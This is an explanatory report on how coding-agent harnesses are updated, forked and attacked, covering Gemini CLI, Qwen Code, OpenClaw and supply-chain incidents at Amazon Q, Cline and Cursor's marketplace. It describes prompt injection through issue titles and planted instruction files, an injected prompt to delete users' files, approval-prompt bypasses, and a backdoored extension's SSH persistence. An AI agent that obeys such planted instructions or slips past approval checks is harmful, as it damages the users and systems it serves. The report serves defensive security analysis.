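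Claude Code's native installation comes close to the requirement, since its updates are on by default and users can turn them off. A regulator might ask whether editing a settings file counts as "easy-to-use", although most developers would find it so. The ordinary Codex command-line program notifies users of updates but doesn't install them by default. Whether that is enough depends on the meaning of "where applicable". The Wikipedia article *Cyber Resilience Act* summarises the duty as covering software that people can reasonably expect to update itself, and people expect different things of a developer's tool and a telephone.

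It is less clear how the opt-out fits with a forced version floor. A user who opted out would be left with a program that doesn't run, though a provider could argue that refusing to start an old copy respects the user's choice because it installs nothing. The argument for a floor is strongest when attackers can use a flaw against other people as well as the machine's owner, and weaker when the provider only wants to stop supporting an old release.

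The same article also describes a rule that manufacturers should, where feasible, release security updates separately from feature updates. This rule could matter more to users of coding agents, because separate releases would let Claude Code's users install security fixes without the new defaults, at least in clear cases such as a repair to the command parser. A change like the move to auto mode would be harder to classify, because Anthropic justified it partly on security grounds.

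## What happens when the harness is forked, replaced or abandoned?

If a harness is open source, a developer who wants its security fixes but not its new defaults can copy the source code and merge only the changes they want. A copy that someone maintains independently is called a fork. The fork's maintainer must find and ship fixes, because the original provider can no longer install anything on the machines that run it.

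### Who may fork a harness, and what a fork loses

OpenAI and Google release their command-line coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, under the Apache License 2.0. Anyone may change and redistribute the code, even commercially, if they pass on the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence does not grant rights to the original's trademarks, so a fork normally gets a new name.

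Anthropic reserves all rights in Claude Code, and use of it is subject to the company's terms. VentureBeat quotes commercial terms that forbid customers from reverse engineering or duplicating Anthropic's services, or using them to build a competing product. A developer can therefore publish a modified Codex without asking OpenAI, but would need Anthropic's permission to publish a modified Claude Code.

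The Apache licence covers Codex's code but not the model service. A fork that uses OpenAI's models still depends on OpenAI's servers, but OpenAI can't repair the fork's sandbox or command parser.

A fork published under a new package name doesn't receive the original provider's updates through the package manager npm, which looks for new versions under the name of the installed package. Google publishes Gemini CLI as "@google/gemini-cli", while Alibaba's Qwen team publishes its fork, Qwen Code, as "@qwen-code/qwen-code". When Google releases a fix, npm finds no update for Qwen Code. Its users can update only after the fork's maintainers notice the fix, work out whether their own code has the flaw, merge the change, test it and release a new version.

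Security scanners may miss known flaws in a fork. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Google/Gemini-Cli package* lists each flaw under Google's package name, so a scanner that matches names won't report the same flaw in a fork published under another name. Attackers can still test the fork for any flaw that Google has publicly fixed.

Merging also gets harder as the two programs diverge, since a fix written for one version of a file may not fit another. Tinfoil writes that it kept its changes to *qwen-code*, its fork of Qwen Code, to a minimum so that the fork would be easier to maintain. A fix by Google still has to pass through Qwen Code's maintainers and then Tinfoil's before it reaches the fork.

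### How one of Google's fixes reached Qwen Code

Gemini CLI normally asks before it runs a shell command, though users can approve certain commands in advance. In June 2025, the security company Tracebit found a way to bypass this prompt. According to SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration*, Tracebit combined two flaws to run shell commands without the user's permission or knowledge, which could have let an attacker copy data off the machine.

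Google at first gave the report a low priority. According to Tracebit's timeline, reproduced by ChannelLife, Google raised the flaw to its highest priority almost four weeks later and released a fix two days after that. Qwen Code's public history began between the report and the fix.

| Date in 2025 | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Tracebit reports the flaw to Google | |
| July 22 | | The team makes its first public commits |
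| July 23 | Google raises the flaw to its highest priority | |
| July 25 | Google releases the fix in version 0.1.14 | |
| July 28 | Tracebit publishes the details | |
| By August 12 | | Version 0.0.6 is out, with Gemini CLI 0.1.15 and 0.1.17 merged in |

The first commits by Qwen (2025) predate Google's fix by three days, so the fork presumably started with the flaw. The release notes for version 0.0.6 list merges of Gemini CLI 0.1.15 and, later, 0.1.17, both of which should contain the fix from 0.1.14. Socket's *@qwen-code/qwen-code-core* showed 0.0.6 as the current version on August 12.

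If the merge kept the fix, Qwen Code's users could get it at most 18 days after Gemini CLI's users and at most 15 days after the details became public. The notes for 0.0.6 cover everything since the project began without identifying the release that first included the fix, so it may have been available earlier.

This was quick for a new project, but Qwen's users had little way of knowing that they had received a security fix. Qwen listed the merge as "sync gemini cli 0.1.15", between repairs to the release process and the tests. Even a user who had read Tracebit's report would have had to know that Gemini CLI 0.1.14 was the fixed version and infer that the merge included the fix.

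### After Qwen Code stopped merging

According to Qwen Code's README, the Qwen team stopped merging Google's changes from version 0.1 onwards, and the last Gemini CLI version it merged was 0.8.2. Since then, a fix by Google has reached Qwen Code only if someone on the Qwen team has copied it or written it separately.

When a provider fixes a security flaw in its harness, it can be hard to tell whether a fork is still exposed. According to GitLab's 2026 advisory, Google tightened how Gemini CLI decides which folders to trust and which tools it may use without asking, because attackers could bypass both checks and run code. The problem was worst on build servers that process other people's contributions. Qwen Code descends from Gemini CLI, but it is unclear whether it still had the flaw or whether its team fixed it. The opening entries of Qwen's *Release v0.15.6*, from about the end of April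 2026, list fixes for memory, display and model selection. They do not mention Google's fix, though the team may have dealt with the flaw elsewhere.

The Qwen Code team does fix flaws of its own. According to the security company Aikido's database of flaws in open-source packages, versions 0.0.1 to 0.7.2 of Qwen Code treated the text-processing commands "awk" and "sed" as read-only, although both can write files or start other programs. According to a second entry, versions up to 0.8.2 checked only the first line of a multi-line command, so a harmful second line could get past the approval prompt if the first line was harmless.

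Both flaws were present in the fork's first version and remained after it separated from Gemini CLI. The first closely resembles the sed flaw that Anthropic fixed in Claude Code in 2025. Each harness has its own parser, so each team has to find and fix much the same mistake itself.

Users who install a fork from an operating system's catalogue must also wait for the catalogue to include the fork's fixes. On November 7, 2026, FreshPorts' *qwen-code* (2026) listed version 0.26.9 in the main catalogue of the FreeBSD operating system and 0.23.0 in its quarterly branch, which some administrators prefer because it changes less often.

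Test results for the original may not hold for the fork either. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had six language models disguise 471 real shell commands as ordinary setup steps in skills for coding agents. They gave the resulting 2,826 skills to Gemini CLI and its fork, Qwen Code. Gemini CLI tried to run the harmful command in about 96% of runs, and Qwen Code did so in 72 to 74%. For skills meant to steal data, the rates were 95.5% for Gemini CLI and 38.5% for Qwen Code.

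This gap is not good evidence that Qwen made the harness safer, because the two agents presumably ran different models, which could explain all of it. The study also used three models to judge each run, and on Qwen Code's runs they agreed no more often than chance. Neither agent recognised the danger often. Only about 2% of all runs ended in an explicit refusal on safety grounds.

### Harnesses with their own release tracks

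Other developers write a harness from scratch and connect it to whichever models their users choose. OpenCode, an open-source alternative to Claude Code, had published 720 releases by early 2026, according to Garry's List. OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot, is another independent agent that people run on their own machines. The companies that serve the models do not control when either program updates.

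OpenClaw offers four release channels. Most users follow "stable". New builds usually go to "beta" first, and the maintainers promote them to stable after vetting. The "dev" channel follows the current source code, including any unfinished features.

The fourth track, "extended-stable", stays on an older month's version and never installs an update automatically. OpenClaw can check for a newer version at startup and notify the user, but the user has to run the update command. If the exact package is unavailable or fails verification, the update stops, and OpenClaw doesn't fall back to another track.

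OpenClaw uses patch numbers 1 to 32 for ordinary releases within a month and reserves 33 and above for extended-stable versions. This suggests that the maintainers can correct an old version without adding newer features, which neither of Claude Code's tracks offers. But an owner who ignores the startup notice gets none of those corrections, and nobody may see the notice on an unattended server.

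### How Anthropic restricted other companies' harnesses

A model provider can't update OpenCode, but it can reject OpenCode's requests to its models. Anthropic did this on January 9, 2026, when people used OpenCode with a Claude subscription.

When a subscriber logs in to Claude Code, Anthropic issues a token, a credential that the harness sends with each request. OpenCode used the same kind of token and, VentureBeat reports, labelled its requests to pass as Claude Code's. That night Anthropic's servers began rejecting those requests. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's account of the episode, users got an error message that their credential was "only authorized for use with Claude Code". PiunikaWeb (2026) reported the same day that Clawdbot had also stopped connecting.

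Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed the block in a post on X, writing that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". His main reason was that unauthorised harnesses cause bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic can't diagnose, and users then blame the model. He also admitted that the new safeguards had automatically banned some accounts by mistake, and said Anthropic was reversing those bans.

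Many developers thought the real reason was money. Anthropic's most expensive individual subscription cost $200 a month, and one commenter on the forum Hacker News estimated that a month of heavy use could cost more than $1,000 at the metered price. Claude Code limits how fast a subscriber can use the model, but an outside harness could run the model all night.

Anthropic's terms had reportedly barred this use for almost two years, so the objections were mostly about how the company enforced them. Garry's List complains that Anthropic gave no warning and no time to change tools. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the move "very customer hostile". Others were more sympathetic. One developer thought a polite error message was the gentlest response available, since Anthropic could have closed the accounts or billed their owners at the metered price.

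Anthropic's next move fits the cost explanation better than the technical one. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in May 2026 that subscribers could use outside harnesses again, but only against a separate monthly credit. The credit limits how much these users cost Anthropic but doesn't make their bugs easier to diagnose. Axios also reports that Anthropic had been struggling to find enough computing capacity.

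The block wasn't a safety measure for the machines involved, because it didn't change OpenCode's code and developers could still connect OpenCode to Claude through the metered service. But developers who went back to Claude Code also went back to receiving Anthropic's updates, whether or not Anthropic intended that.

The block also had limited effect because other companies were willing to serve the same harness. OpenCode's makers quickly launched a $200 subscription that reportedly reached the models through a business gateway. They also announced that they were working with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans in OpenCode. Garry's List says that Google, by contrast, imposed its own restrictions within days of Anthropic's.

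Anthropic has also restricted access for whole companies. In June 2025 it gave Windsurf, which makes a coding environment, less than a week's notice before cutting nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models. In August 2025 it revoked OpenAI's access under terms that forbid use by competitors. Developers who build on an outside harness therefore depend on two companies, one that can change the harness and another that can cut off its access to the model.

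### How Google retired Gemini CLI

Google used the same kind of server control to move people off its own harness. On May 19, 2026, *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) announced that a new program, Antigravity CLI, would replace Gemini CLI for consumers. It said that users now wanted several agents to work together and that Google could serve them better with one product. Antigravity CLI keeps Gemini CLI's most important features, but Google conceded that it wouldn't have every feature at first.

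Google couldn't make this change through an update, because Antigravity CLI is a separate program that users have to install themselves. Instead, it set June 18 as the day its servers would stop responding to Gemini CLI for free users and Pro and Ultra subscribers. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that these users can no longer log in to Gemini CLI with a Google account. Companies with a Standard or Enterprise licence kept their access, as did anyone with a paid API key for Google's metered service.

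Meanwhile, the security company AIR had found Plugin4Shell, a flaw that lets whoever controls a plugin's source code replace the plugin even if the user has pinned a reviewed version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* lists Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI as affected. AIR told the companies in June, after Google had announced the replacement, so the flaw can't have been the reason for it. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that Google answered on August 4 that Gemini CLI was deprecated and would not get a patch.

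Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* concludes that every existing installation of Gemini CLI will stay exposed to this flaw indefinitely. That is plausible, but calling the program "deprecated" is misleading because Google still updates it. Google's notice promised enterprise customers further updates, and Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* lists version 0.64.0 on October 14, four months after the consumer cut-off. In September alone, Google released fixes for the sandbox, prompt injection through build files and the way Gemini CLI loads its extensions.

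None of the changes listed from mid-August to mid-October mentions the pinning flaw. The closest, in version 0.60.0, concerns the file paths that extensions can use. Google may have fixed the flaw without listing it, since release notes can omit a fix. Claude Code 2.1.179 fixed the same flaw, and Digital Matters found that Anthropic's notes for that version don't mention it. But Google also said that no patch would come, so current versions are most likely still vulnerable.

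The decision is hard to justify by the effort a fix would take. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line of code that compares the downloaded version with the pinned one and stops if they differ. Google was already shipping new versions every week or two to customers who could have received the fix.

A consumer whose login no longer works has little reason to start Gemini CLI, so the cut-off probably removed many people from danger even though the program is still on their disks. The most exposed users are the ones Google still serves, namely companies with licences and developers who pay for an API key.

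According to Help Net Security, Google advises users to move to Antigravity, which has no system for pinning plugins and so isn't exposed to this bypass. If that is right, people who move can no longer keep a plugin at a version they have reviewed.

Antigravity also has what Lyalin and Mullen call a "server-side harness", so Google can presumably change part of it without changing anything on the user's machine. Anyone can add the missing line to Gemini CLI's public code and publish a fork, but Antigravity CLI's code isn't public. In *Google antigravity-cli*, a discussion on FreeBSD's forum, a user explains that this makes it impossible to build a FreeBSD version. The user got the Linux version running through emulation, but only with its sandbox features off.

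### When the fork and the model both run locally

Qwen Code can also work without any company's servers, because it supports Ollama and vLLM, which run models on the user's own hardware. Qwen publishes open-weight models to use with them. If a developer uses this setup, Google can't update the harness and nobody can withdraw the model.

Suppose a developer set this up with Qwen Code 0.7.2, one of the versions that treat awk as read-only, and never updated it. The agent then reads a project file containing an instruction planted by an attacker. The model follows the instruction and outputs an awk command that starts another program. Qwen Code classes the command as read-only and runs it without asking for approval.

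The server-side checks on a hosted model don't apply here, because the text never leaves the machine. Qwen long ago published a version that rejects the command, but it can't install that version on a machine whose owner doesn't download it.

The remaining protection has to come from the machine's owner, who can run the agent under a separate user account or in a container that holds only the project's files. This limits the damage even if both the model and the harness fail. Disconnecting the machine from the network stops a command from sending files to an attacker, but not from deleting them. A machine that runs a local model but stays online is more exposed, because the agent can still read hostile web pages and a successful attack can still send data out.

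Qwen can offer new versions online, through npm or its own installer, as long as the developer runs the published package. Once developers change the code, installing the next official version would overwrite their changes, so they have to merge each of Qwen's fixes by hand, as Qwen once did with Google's.

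## How have attackers used the update channel?

Attackers have gotten malicious releases into the update channels of coding agents or their editor extensions at least three times since July 2025. Machines that update through such a channel install a malicious release just as they would a security fix. Most people who use a coding agent don't read new versions, and many don't choose when to install them. Developers who merge every fix by hand can read a change before it runs, but they get security fixes late.

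### What one malicious release can reach

A harness runs with the user's privileges on a machine that usually holds source code, passwords and keys to cloud services. Editor extensions are in a similar position. Cursor, a code editor built on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), runs extensions with the editor's own permissions, according to the anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An extension can therefore very likely open the developer's files and tools.

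A malicious extension may also be able to read the editor's stored secrets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* reports that the security company LayerX found that any installed extension could read the API keys and session tokens that Cursor kept on the machine. LayerX rated the flaw's severity 8.2 out of 10. Cursor reportedly replied that users are responsible for setting their own trust boundaries, and it had not fixed the flaw by April 28, 2026. At that time, an attacker who controlled one popular extension could have collected those keys without exploiting another flaw.

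Attackers can also try to get onto developers' machines without the update channel, by publishing a look-alike package. MyBroadband's *Hackers try to hijack developers using Claude Code* (2025) describes an npm package named "@chatgptclaude_club/claude-code", which contained the real Claude Code and three extra files. These files copied the user's prompts, conversations and login data to the attacker. The package's page could link to Anthropic's real source repository because npm doesn't check such links.

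The look-alike package appeared in August 2025 and went through 19 versions. It could infect only developers who picked it instead of the genuine package. It had 435 downloads by the time npm removed it in late October, while the genuine package averaged more than five million a week.

Attackers can also bypass the update channel by getting the agent to install malicious software. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* describes a case from October 2026, when the company Forever Security found a file of false "engineering guidelines" in a customer's Downloads folder. The file had the name Codex looks for when reading a project's standing instructions. It contained instructions for Codex to change its settings, connect to an outside tool server and install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation. In the company's own tests, Codex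 ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

A malicious release in the genuine channel can succeed without a mistake by the developer or the agent. The attacker can enter through the source repository, the build system, the publishing credentials, or the marketplace that distributes copies to users. The later the entry point, the fewer of the provider's own checks the malicious code has to pass. In March 2026, OpenAI's signing workflow ran a malicious library, which shows that the build system is exposed, although OpenAI found no altered software.

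### Amazon Q: a change to the source

In July 2025, an attacker added code to the public source repository of Amazon Q, a coding agent that runs as a VS Code extension. Amazon's own release process then included the code in version 1.84.0. Amazon said that a GitHub token with too much access had let the attacker add the code.

The added code contained a prompt that told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, which the agent would have done with ordinary commands. Amazon said that a syntax error stopped the code from running and that nothing changed in customers' systems. The company replaced the release with version 1.85.0.

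The attacker's mistake protected these users, since the code had already passed through Amazon's release process. A working version would have reached them the same way and under the same name.

### How Cline's users got a second agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent with a command-line program and extensions for several editors. On February 17, 2026, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, an unauthorised person published version 2.3.0 of the command-line program on npm. Cline's maintainers said in an advisory, quoted by The Hacker News, that this person used a compromised publishing token. npm accepts such a token as proof that an upload comes from the maintainers.

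The package had one addition, a post-install instruction that installed the latest version of OpenClaw, the independent agent described in the previous section. Cline's maintainers reported no other changes and no malicious behaviour, but they had not authorised the installation of OpenClaw.

Version 2.3.0 was available for about eight hours. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software supply chains, estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times in that period. Like other npm totals, this figure counts downloads, not people. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the instruction evidently worked on some machines. Cline's extensions for VS Code and the JetBrains editors were not affected.

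Cline's maintainers revoked the token and released version 2.4.0. OpenClaw is a separate program, so updating Cline presumably left it installed, and users had to find and remove it themselves.

Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, considered the overall impact low. OpenClaw isn't malicious, and the installation did not start its background service. That is a fair judgement of this release, but the attacker could have installed something much worse. Even a harmless agent is a security risk if the machine's owner doesn't know it is there, because the owner is unlikely to install its security fixes.

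### How did the attacker get Cline's token?

The usual explanation involves another AI agent. To save the maintainers work, Cline's repository had an automated workflow in which Claude read and answered new issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can submit. A change to the repository on December 21, 2025, introduced a weakness in this workflow.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found that the workflow gave Claude more permissions than it needed. An attacker could put instructions in the title of an issue, and Claude might follow them and run commands in Cline's build system. The triage job and the nightly release job shared a store of temporary build files, so an attacker who controlled the triage job could interfere with the release job and steal its publishing credentials. The nightly credentials gave the same access as those for ordinary releases.

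The Hacker News writes that this "is exactly what happened". The evidence it reports supports a weaker conclusion:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone published version 2.3.0 with a compromised token | Established | The maintainers' advisory |
| The release installed OpenClaw | Established | The advisory, supported by Microsoft's observation |
| The triage workflow could expose publishing credentials | Well supported | Khan's research |
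| The attacker got the token through that workflow | Inferred | The weakness led to the right kind of credential, and Khan's discovery came before the attack |

The inference is plausible, but the attacker could also have stolen the token from a maintainer's computer or another service, and the quoted advisory does not explain how it leaked. The Hacker News says it isn't clear who was behind the attack. If the inference is right, an attacker misled one agent in Cline's build system to install another agent on developers' machines.

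In either case, the token still worked on February 17. Its holder could publish directly to npm without changing Cline's source code, so someone reviewing only the public repository would presumably have seen nothing wrong.

### Eleven hours on Cursor's marketplace

The attack on Claude Code's users on October 29, 2026 entered the channel at an even later stage. Microsoft's terms prevent other companies' editors from using its extension marketplace, so Cursor runs its own. Cursor's marketplace served a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time that day.

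The copy appeared under the extension's genuine identity. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security: "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real." Phorion, a security company that analysed the copy, says Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user changes the setting, so a developer could receive the copy without doing anything.

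Launching Claude Code could also update the extension, according to a 2025 Anthropic advisory that GitLab reproduces. Anthropic stopped these updates in editors' built-in terminals six days after the attack. The timing suggests but doesn't prove a connection, and it is unclear whether any users received malicious copies this way.

Cursor first named only version 2.1.313, then added 2.1.312. Both were builds for Windows and macOS. People needed to act only if they had installed or updated the extension from Cursor's marketplace during those hours, so the version number alone can't identify a malicious copy.

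According to Cursor, at most 5,000 users potentially received one. *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026), a Russian news report, presents this upper limit as about 5,000 affected systems.

### What the malicious copy did

The attacker had inserted code at the beginning of the extension's main file and left the rest looking normal. The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the user never opened Claude Code.

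The code was mainly meant to give the attacker lasting access through SSH, a protocol for logging in to a computer remotely. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys that could log in as the developer. It also opened a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could connect back. The code retried this connection about once a minute, kept running after the editor closed, and set itself to restart after a reboot.

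It also sent the attacker a description of the machine, including its name, operating system and public internet address, the user's account name, and the email address in the user's git settings. Along with this, it sent the names of up to 40 environment variables that seemed to hold passwords, tokens or cloud credentials. Programs often read their secrets from such variables.

The code sent the variables' names but not their values. Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, says the list would still have shown the attacker which machines held useful credentials and which to enter first. Microsoft published its own analysis on October 30 and, according to Mynavi News, also found the attempts to add a key, open a tunnel and survive a restart.

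### Why remote access mostly failed

An attacker can use a key only if the machine accepts SSH logins. Many Macs and Windows computers don't, and turning them on requires administrator rights. Cursor said that the extension lacked those rights on most of these computers, so the attacker couldn't have logged in.

The code also contained mistakes, described in TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH*. On a Mac, it lacked the permissions to check whether remote login was off, so the check returned an error and the code skipped the step that would have turned the service on. On Windows, it tried to turn on the service with a Unix program that a standard Windows installation doesn't have.

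Some machines were still open to the attacker. If a Mac already accepted remote logins, the attacker could use the key immediately, and Hall warned that it would also work if the owner turned on remote login later. The Russian report adds that the code could also succeed if the user ran Cursor as an administrator. It found no figure for how many machines had a working connection.

The failed logins shouldn't be very reassuring, because the malicious code was already running with the developer's privileges and could have copied source code and credentials without SSH. TecnoAndroid suggests that the attackers probably planned to log in and collect credentials by hand. Most of the affected developers seem to have escaped worse harm because of the attackers' choice of method, not because of any safeguard in the update channel.

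### Why the next update did not clean the machine

An independent researcher said that Anthropic released version 2.1.314 of the extension several hours after the malicious copy was published. Installing the new version replaced the tampered extension but left the attacker's key in the user's SSH settings. It also left the scripts that reopened the connection, which were stored outside the extension and kept running after the file that had created them was gone. Uninstalling the extension didn't remove the key or the scripts either.

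Cursor worked with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline, which stopped both the connections and the reports. This protected every affected machine at once without the owners having to install anything, but it left the key and the scripts on disk.

Cursor therefore published cleanup scripts for macOS and Windows. It also advised owners to disconnect affected machines, consider rebuilding them, and use a trusted computer to change every credential those machines could reach. The last step mattered because Cursor couldn't rule out that someone had used the backdoor to steal credentials.

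Anthropic could in principle have shipped a version of the extension that found and deleted the key. However, an extension that edits a user's login settings without asking does much the same thing as the malware. Deleting the key also wouldn't have shown the owner whether an intruder had already got in. An ordinary update repairs only the provider's own program, so the owner has to deal with the rest of the machine.

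### From a supplier's key to the marketplace

For two weeks, the public did not know how the attacker had reached the marketplace. Phorion's chief technology officer said the release had come from Anthropic's official account there, and the independent researcher titled a post "Anthropic hacked". An Anthropic employee replied on X that nobody had broken into the company's systems or its employees' laptops. Phorion corrected its first report, which had named Open VSX, an open marketplace that several editors share.

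Cursor explained the intrusion on November 13, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (2026). It started when an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a supplier it used for training and running models.

| What the attacker held | What it opened | What the attacker found there |
|---|---|---|
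| The key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | A shared data store, for reading only | Records of coding-agent sessions, some containing credentials |
| Credentials from those records | Online services that Cursor used | Archived source code, support data and more credentials |
| A stolen internal credential | The cache behind Cursor's marketplace | The copies of extensions that users download |

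The session records, mostly from 2025, came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. They were dangerous because such records can include passwords from any file the agent reads. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the credentials in the records affected fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers. The attacker was still able to use them to take the attack further.

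According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor's monitoring had detected unusual activity, and the company had revoked the Fireworks key, replaced exposed credentials and shut down some internal services. But the attacker already had a credential that could publish to the marketplace, and it evidently still worked on October 29. In both this case and Cline's, one working credential was enough to send code to thousands of users.

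It is less clear how long the attacker had to prepare. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions at Fireworks. The company discovered one on October 6, and on October 24 an intruder reached its development machines through another supplier. If the earlier intrusion exposed Cursor's key, the attacker may have had more than three weeks, but if the later one did, the whole path to the marketplace took about five days.

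Cursor's explanation also corrects the early report about Anthropic's account. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that the attacker placed the copies "directly on the cache" that served the marketplace. A cache holds files ready for download, so the attacker didn't need access to Anthropic's source code, build system or publishing account. Microsoft confirmed that its own marketplace and the Claude Code package on npm had not distributed the malicious copy.

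Someone altered the extension on Cursor's servers after publication, so no check inside Anthropic could have stopped the change. Anthropic couldn't withdraw the altered copy either. Cursor had to remove it and shut the marketplace down while it looked for other altered extensions. It found none and later rebuilt the marketplace.

So people who used Claude Code in Cursor were relying on the security of Anthropic, Cursor and Fireworks, though probably few of them knew that Fireworks was involved. An extra marketplace lets a provider reach more users, but it also adds a company whose mistakes can put malicious code on those users' machines under the provider's name.

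### How quickly does a malicious release spread?

A malicious release can do harm even if the publisher withdraws it quickly. Nx Console, an editor extension for the build tool Nx, reaches developers in a similar way to coding agents. On May 18, 2026, a malicious version was reportedly available for 18 minutes, and automatic updates delivered it to users in that time.

Cline's bad release averaged about 500 downloads an hour. At that rate, a release available for 18 minutes would get about 150 downloads, but a more popular extension could reach far more people. Automatic updates make a briefly available bad release more dangerous because some editors will check for a new version during that time, even if nobody is at the keyboard.

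The same speed helps a provider send out the corrected version. But the attacker's code only needs to run once to leave something behind, as it did on Cursor users' machines, and a correction that arrives an hour later can't prevent that.

Outsiders helped expose these attacks. According to the Russian report, Phorion was the first to notice suspicious activity on users' computers in the Cursor case. Sharma argues that security software should recognise a coding extension that plants login keys within seconds, yet the malicious copy stayed available for about 11 hours.

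The table compares the attacks on the three coding agents.

| Incident | Entry point | Time available | Reach | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Source repository | Until Amazon replaced version 1.84.0 | Users who installed that version, but the code failed to run | Security researchers alerted Amazon |
| Cline command-line program, February 17, 2026 | Publishing token, possibly stolen through the build system | About 8 hours | Roughly 4,000 downloads | The first detection is unclear; Microsoft saw a rise in OpenClaw installations |
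| Claude Code extension, October 29, 2026 | Cache of Cursor's marketplace | About 11 hours | At most 5,000 users | Phorion noticed suspicious activity on users' computers |

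## What protects the channel, and is it safer to wait before updating?

The attacks on Amazon Q, Cline and Cursor's marketplace entered the update channel at three points: the source repository, the publishing credentials and the store of finished copies. Most defences guard only one of these. Waiting before installing an update can help against all three kinds of attack, but it also delays security fixes.

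### What each defence proves

A matching checksum shows that the user's file is identical to the one used to compute the checksum. This catches a damaged download or a file that an attacker swapped on a download server. But an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the checksum next to it, so Anthropic also signs its list of checksums.

Code signing proves that the holder of a secret key approved the program. An editor that checked for Anthropic's signature would have rejected the altered extension in Cursor's marketplace, because the attacker changed the file after Anthropic published it. Signing doesn't protect users if someone steals the key or if the company unknowingly signs malicious code. It also doesn't show how old a program is, so an old version of Claude Code with a dozen known flaws still has a valid signature.

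Short-lived publishing credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen token. The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) explains that npm used to accept tokens that could last indefinitely. npm revoked those tokens in December 2025, and tokens from an ordinary login now typically last two hours. Two hours is still long enough to upload malware, and maintainers can still create 90-day tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. Cline's attacker published with a stolen token in February 2026, two months after the change.

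Trusted publishing removes the stored token, so a thief has none to steal. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), a maintainer tells npm which repository and automated workflow may publish a package. Each time the workflow runs, it gets a credential that expires within minutes. However, anyone who can start the workflow can publish.

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source and build process produced a package. Checking this record can reveal that somebody built the package elsewhere and uploaded it with a stolen token. The attestation doesn't show whether the source code was safe.

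A public release log lets outsiders see every release a company acknowledges. The Hacker News reports that Google extended such a log to its Android apps in May 2026, so that anyone can check whether an app on a phone is one Google meant to distribute. A log alone can't stop someone from sending a special version to a single victim, but it makes this harder to hide, because anyone who checks would either find that version in the log or see that it is missing.

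In a staged rollout, a provider sends a release to a small share of users first. This limits how many people get a bad version before someone notices, but it doesn't verify the code.

The Update Framework, an open design for software updaters, divides the signing among several roles so that one stolen key isn't enough:

- The root role determines which keys are valid for the other roles and can replace a stolen one. Its keys normally stay offline.
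- The targets role signs the checksums of the programs themselves.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of these records, so that an attacker can't combine old and new ones.
- The timestamp role frequently signs a short statement of which snapshot is newest, and each statement soon expires.

An attacker who controls a download server could keep offering an old, validly signed version with a known flaw (an N-day). Under The Update Framework, the updater would detect this because it had received no fresh timestamp. A provider can also require several people to sign for one role. These measures don't help if authorized signers sign a program that contains an attacker's code.

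| Defence | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums | Anthropic signs a list that covers every build | The installer compares its download with a published checksum |
| Code signing | macOS and Windows programs; on Linux, the repositories and the list of checksums | macOS and Windows programs |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Available through npm; use unclear | Available through npm; use unclear |
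| Provenance attestation | Unavailable on npm for a private source repository | Available on npm, because the source is public |
| Public release log | None apparent | None apparent, apart from any record of npm attestations |
| Staged rollout | The stable track; gradual release promised for changes that might reduce quality | None apparent for stable releases |
| The Update Framework | No apparent use | No apparent use |

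GitHub says npm doesn't offer provenance for packages built from private repositories, and this restriction explains the provenance row. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source, so users presumably have to rely on Anthropic's own signatures.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

In July 2026, the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security found malicious code in certain versions of four npm packages for AsyncAPI, a standard for describing how programs exchange messages. Some of these packages are downloaded millions of times a week. According to @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026), the code stole developers' credentials and used them to publish more malicious packages. It also changed the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and other coding tools so that opening an infected project would run the malware again.

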